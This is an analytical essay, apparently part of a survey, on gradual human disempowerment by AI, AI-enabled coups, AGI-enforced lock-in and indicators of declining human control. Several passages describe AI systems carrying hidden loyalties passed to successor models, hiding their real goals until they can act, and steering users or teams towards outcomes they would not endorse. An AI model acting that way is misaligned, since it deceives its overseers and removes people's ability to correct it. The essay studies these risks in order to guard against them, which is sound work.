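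Protection in one area can also create a new weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens who once funded the state through their taxes would depend on it for food and rent. The state could threaten to stop their payments, and they would have no taxes to withhold in response. A government that could block manipulative AI content would also gain control over what its citizens read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would guard against abuse of that control, but manipulating voters could then do more damage.

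*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process within government. Suppose officials let AI allocate public resources, and the AI favours whichever problems get the most attention. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more. People then get less practice in judging decisions, and eventually lose the ability to challenge them. This last step is the least convincing, because people can often relearn a lost skill unless something stops them from trying.

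The tobacco example also supports a more hopeful view. Doctors, courts and legislatures eventually acted, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to just over 10%. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, for leaving out this kind of resistance. Still, the response to tobacco took decades, and it came from people whom the companies couldn't replace. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns a world where AI can replace judges, researchers and officials too.

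### Seizing power with AI

A would-be dictator has always needed a great deal of help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattack, along with robots that can replace soldiers. It describes three dangers:

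- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If engineers trained the robots to follow both the law and the leader, without settling which came first, the robots might carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the army. Researchers have already shown on a small scale that a model can hide its real goal until it has a chance to act on it.
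- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or design new weapons.

A plotter might not need to control a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After a takeover, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI.

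Davidson and colleagues think good safeguards could make the risk very low. Governments could, for instance, buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties, and companies could share their best systems with several outside bodies.

Wider access to AI also carries risks. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post about a powerful Anthropic model, argues that as similar abilities spread to other companies and eventually to openly available models, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Sharing AI with a few accountable institutions, such as courts and legislatures, might avoid much of this danger.

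Gradually handing government work to AI would make a sudden seizure of power much easier. A government that has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, even if only to save money, has removed many of the people who could refuse to help a coup.

### How authoritarian regimes have ended

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) compiles data on more than 1,900 political regimes between 1789 and 2016. Regimes in the data most often ended through coups or changes that their own rulers directed.

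But the end of a regime often doesn't give people control of their government. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. When assassins killed President Sadat of Egypt in 1981, his deputy took over and the regime continued. The Iranian revolution of 1979 replaced the Shah with clerics.

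The measured length of a regime also depends on how researchers separate one regime from the next. Geddes and colleagues treat the Shah's monarchy in Iran as one regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues split the same years at a foreign invasion in 1941 and a coup in 1953. In judging whether harm is permanent, the time people spend without control of their government matters more than how long each ruling group lasts, so a country can have many short regimes and still make little progress towards popular control.

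AI could interfere with every common way in which regimes end:

| How a regime ends | Example | How AI could prevent it | What might still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | AI continues the ruler's policies, or medical advances prolong the ruler's life | Heirs fight over who commands the AI |
| The elite splits | Army officers overthrow Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | AI detects plots and replaces officers | The engineers who train the AI become a new elite |
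| The public revolts | Protests drive out Tunisia's president in 2011 | AI identifies organisers early, and armed machines obey orders to fire | Protesters use AI too, or sabotage the machines |
| Another country defeats it | Germany in 1945 | One country gains an overwhelming military lead | Rivals catch up |
| The rulers reform it | Taiwan's move to democracy in the 1980s and 1990s | A ruler who needs no workers or taxpayers feels less pressure to reform | A ruler or successor decides to reform anyway |

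Preventing revolt would matter more to autocrats now than in 1970. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that popular protest was becoming a more common way for autocrats to lose power, while coups were becoming rarer. Protest often works because soldiers hesitate to shoot their neighbours, but machines used in their place might shoot without hesitation.

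Economic growth could also help autocrats. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low and when growth was slow or negative. A dictatorship that AI made rich might therefore become more stable even without better surveillance. The finding is only a correlation, but it counts against the hope that an unpopular AI-run government would fail on its own.

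Dependence on AI would give a ruler new weaknesses, though. Human soldiers might disobey, but they are unlikely to all do so at once, whereas one hidden flaw in software shared by 100,000 robots could disable them all or give somebody else command. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear could also be used against a dictator. These weaknesses might end a dictatorship, but whoever exploited them, such as the chief engineer, would not necessarily return power to the public.

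### Lock-in and the chance of escape

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examined whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let a set of values or an institution last almost indefinitely. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. They call a feature of society locked in when its long-run future was uncertain before some moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore still change, but only within a narrow range.

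Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, summarises how this might work. Imagine that one government dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it.
2. It gives this AGI authority over the police and army, whose machines also obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
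4. As working copies learn and change, it compares them with the original and corrects any that have drifted.

Human institutions can't do the last step. Judges today argue about what the American founders meant, but they can't ask them. MacAskill also imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the army, police and Politburo with copies. A later regime that could choose the values of every new AI, and perhaps of every child, could create a population that sincerely supported it, so it might not need to frighten its subjects.

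MacAskill argues that history could settle into a lasting state even though it has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. Rulers have lost power because they died, misjudged events, faced new technologies or met foreign enemies, and advanced AI might reduce all of these sources of change. He expects events this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends heavily on AGI arriving soon and causing very rapid technological progress.

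A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the regime's risk of losing power changes over time.

A hypothetical regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year would have a more than 99% chance of falling within 500 years. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance of falling in its first ten years, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of falling stays at 10% per period, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the chance of falling halves with each new period, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling.

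The historical evidence suggests the opposite. Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk of a pre-modern state ending rose over its first two centuries. Rulers with advanced AI might reverse this pattern, but they would depend on systems that nobody had tested for even fifty years. An AGI checking copies of itself could also miss an error in the original. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in as a weak point of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

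### Would people stay powerless?

Gradual disempowerment would become permanent only if AI replaced people in almost all important work, institutions stopped serving people they no longer needed, and people were unable to reverse this. AI is furthest from replacing people in physical work, so those who maintain its power supply, for example, would keep some bargaining power for longer.

Oil states offer some evidence on whether institutions stop serving people they don't need. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues say such governments tend to be less answerable to them. In Qatar, citizens are rich but have little say over who rules. Yet Norway has large oil revenues and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth. Pensioners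 also keep their votes and incomes after they stop working.

These counterexamples are encouraging, but they don't fully match a society whose institutions no longer need people. Norway still needs its people's labour, and pensioners have working children and a share in a system everyone expects to use one day. Laws and habits might protect people in such a society for a long time, but there is little evidence of how long.

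Early on, voters and owners could probably take back what they had delegated to AI. A city that dislikes its AI contractor can end the contract, and shareholders can dismiss a board. Later, each withdrawal would be harder. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company with strict human oversight could lose out to rivals without it. They also cite a comparison between today's owners and the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful before the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

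Much therefore depends on how much economic output a country would lose by keeping people in charge, which nobody knows. A democracy could easily choose to keep human control of major decisions if that made its economy 2% smaller, but few countries would if it halved the economy, especially if they had hostile neighbours. The loss might be small, because people don't have to approve every transaction to stay in control. They could decide a few large questions, such as who governs, what AI may own and when to replace it, and those decisions don't need to be fast. But people would need to understand the choices and be able to enforce their decisions.

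Jedlička thinks people would resist much sooner. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also compares reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers' fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. Expectations could similarly stop the loss of control if enough people came to believe it was happening and acted together before it was true. Expectations could also speed it up if people concluded that resistance was hopeless.

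Competition between countries makes a world dictatorship less likely, because a country that goes badly wrong has rivals and its citizens may have somewhere to flee. Bales notes that the world has always had several centres of power, even when the United States was strongest after the Cold War. But competition also pushes governments to delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if careful countries gave up much of the benefit of AI, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least control.

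Permanent disempowerment could happen without a single world government, because competition between countries might not last. MacAskill describes a world where defence is so much easier than attack that no country can conquer another, so each regime could keep its territory indefinitely. Countries might also sign treaties that AGI would enforce on all of them.

AI itself might protect people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI "delegates" that would represent individuals and keep up with faster systems. Millions of people might use these delegates to notice a bad law, explain it and organise against it within a day. This is one of the better replies to the argument that ordinary people would be too slow to respond.

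However, giving individuals reliable AI delegates would not guarantee good institutions. A company's AI could serve its shareholders faithfully while the economy as a whole moved away from what most people wanted. Richer people might also have more capable delegates, much as they have better lawyers now.

Trust in a delegate could also grow for bad reasons. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only give advice, and finds that the system gains real power as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's own answers affect how quickly this happens, so testing single answers before release can't show how much influence the system will eventually have.

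*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a stage before AI competes with people directly, when teams of people and AI may outperform people working alone, even if the AI steers the teams towards results their members wouldn't otherwise endorse. Important work could then drift away from human values while every team still had a person in it, so requiring "a human in the loop" wouldn't prevent this.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he agrees with their argument, doubts that people would survive disempowerment for long, and knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they think people can still intervene. They favour taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and required human oversight of critical decisions.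 They expect these measures only to delay disempowerment, because companies have more reason to get around a restriction the more it costs them.

A long period of declining human control seems plausible, but for it to become permanent, some force would have to stop people who wanted to change the arrangement. Competition could do this for as long as it lasted, and a dictator with reliable AI could do it more directly. Without either, a disempowered public would probably get many chances to recover, though it might not recognise or use them.

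### Can a prosperous future be a catastrophe?

Suppose in 2150 everyone is healthy and safe and has plenty of free time, but AI systems run the economy and write the laws, and people can do nothing to change either. Sienicki and Sienicki would still count this as permanent disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen.

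Someone who thinks only well-being matters could disagree, because people in 2150 would be better off than almost anyone in history. On that view, their lack of power would be no worse than a passenger's inability to fly the plane. Many people today have almost no influence over their government and still live good lives. Human control has also produced wars and famines, so AI might govern better.

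Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures are flourishing in some ways, with artists who have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but they have little influence within the countries around them. The comparison may not support the hopeful view, though, because few people would deny that losing self-government harmed Indigenous nations.

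Even someone who cares only about comfort has a practical reason to value control, which works partly as insurance against bad government. If an AI government had a 1% chance in each century of starting to treat people badly, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. People who could replace it might suffer for a few years, but people who couldn't might suffer forever.

People might vote for AI government after a fair debate because they preferred its results, and their consent would remove part of the objection to it. They would still have control, and so wouldn't count as disempowered, as long as they could reverse the decision. An irreversible vote would bind later generations who never had a say.

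Another difficulty is that the AI systems might matter morally. MacAskill points out that an AI takeover would probably leave behind a growing civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long-term future must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He suspects most readers do believe this, but it is a value judgement that evidence about jobs or elections can't settle.

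These disagreements affect the label more than the immediate policy. Someone who values only well-being and someone who values self-government could both insist on keeping the power to replace an AI system, since neither can be sure that it will continue to work well.

### Signs of declining control

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Data exist for some of the possible signs:

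| Possible sign | Data so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | About 60% in the United States for over a century, on the measure Kulveit and colleagues use | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Consumer spending as a share of the economy | About 70% in the United States | It could stay high while AI made people's choices for them |
| Company decisions and spending without human approval | Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this but give no figures | Companies have little reason to report it |
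| Conversations in which AI could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, according to *Who's in Charge?* | The data cover one company's users |
| Whether elections decide who governs | 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, according to the V-Dem Institute | Most changes so far have causes other than AI |

The economic figures show no general loss of human influence. Some other measures of workers' share of income have fallen by several percentage points in the United States since 2000, but most of that fall came before modern chatbots. The V-Dem count is more worrying, because it showed autocracies outnumbering democracies for the first time in more than twenty years. If AI does make autocracies harder to remove, the number of countries that are already autocratic when that happens will matter.

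*Who's in Charge?* offers the most direct evidence about AI. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases such as Claude confirming a user's delusion or writing a personal message that the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases were rare, but they became more common over the period studied, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. With hundreds of millions of chatbot users, even a rare problem affects many people. But the study measured the potential for harm in individual conversations, and a society could keep control of its government even if many of its people trusted AI too much.

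Human control over military AI may be even harder to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human authority could decline in steps too small to detect until people had given it up. It calls for a clear definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems and for studies that follow the same systems over time. For example, an army might record how often its officers reject the targets an AI recommends. A fall from 20% to 1% could mean that the AI had improved or that the officers had stopped checking. To tell the difference, researchers would need to insert some deliberately bad recommendations.

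Civilian institutions could use a similar test. A parliament could order a ministry to change how its AI decides benefit claims, then record how long the change took, what it cost and whether the ministry fully complied. It could also require the ministry to switch suppliers every few years. If such changes became slower and more expensive, people would be losing control, even if benefits still arrived on time and almost everyone was satisfied.
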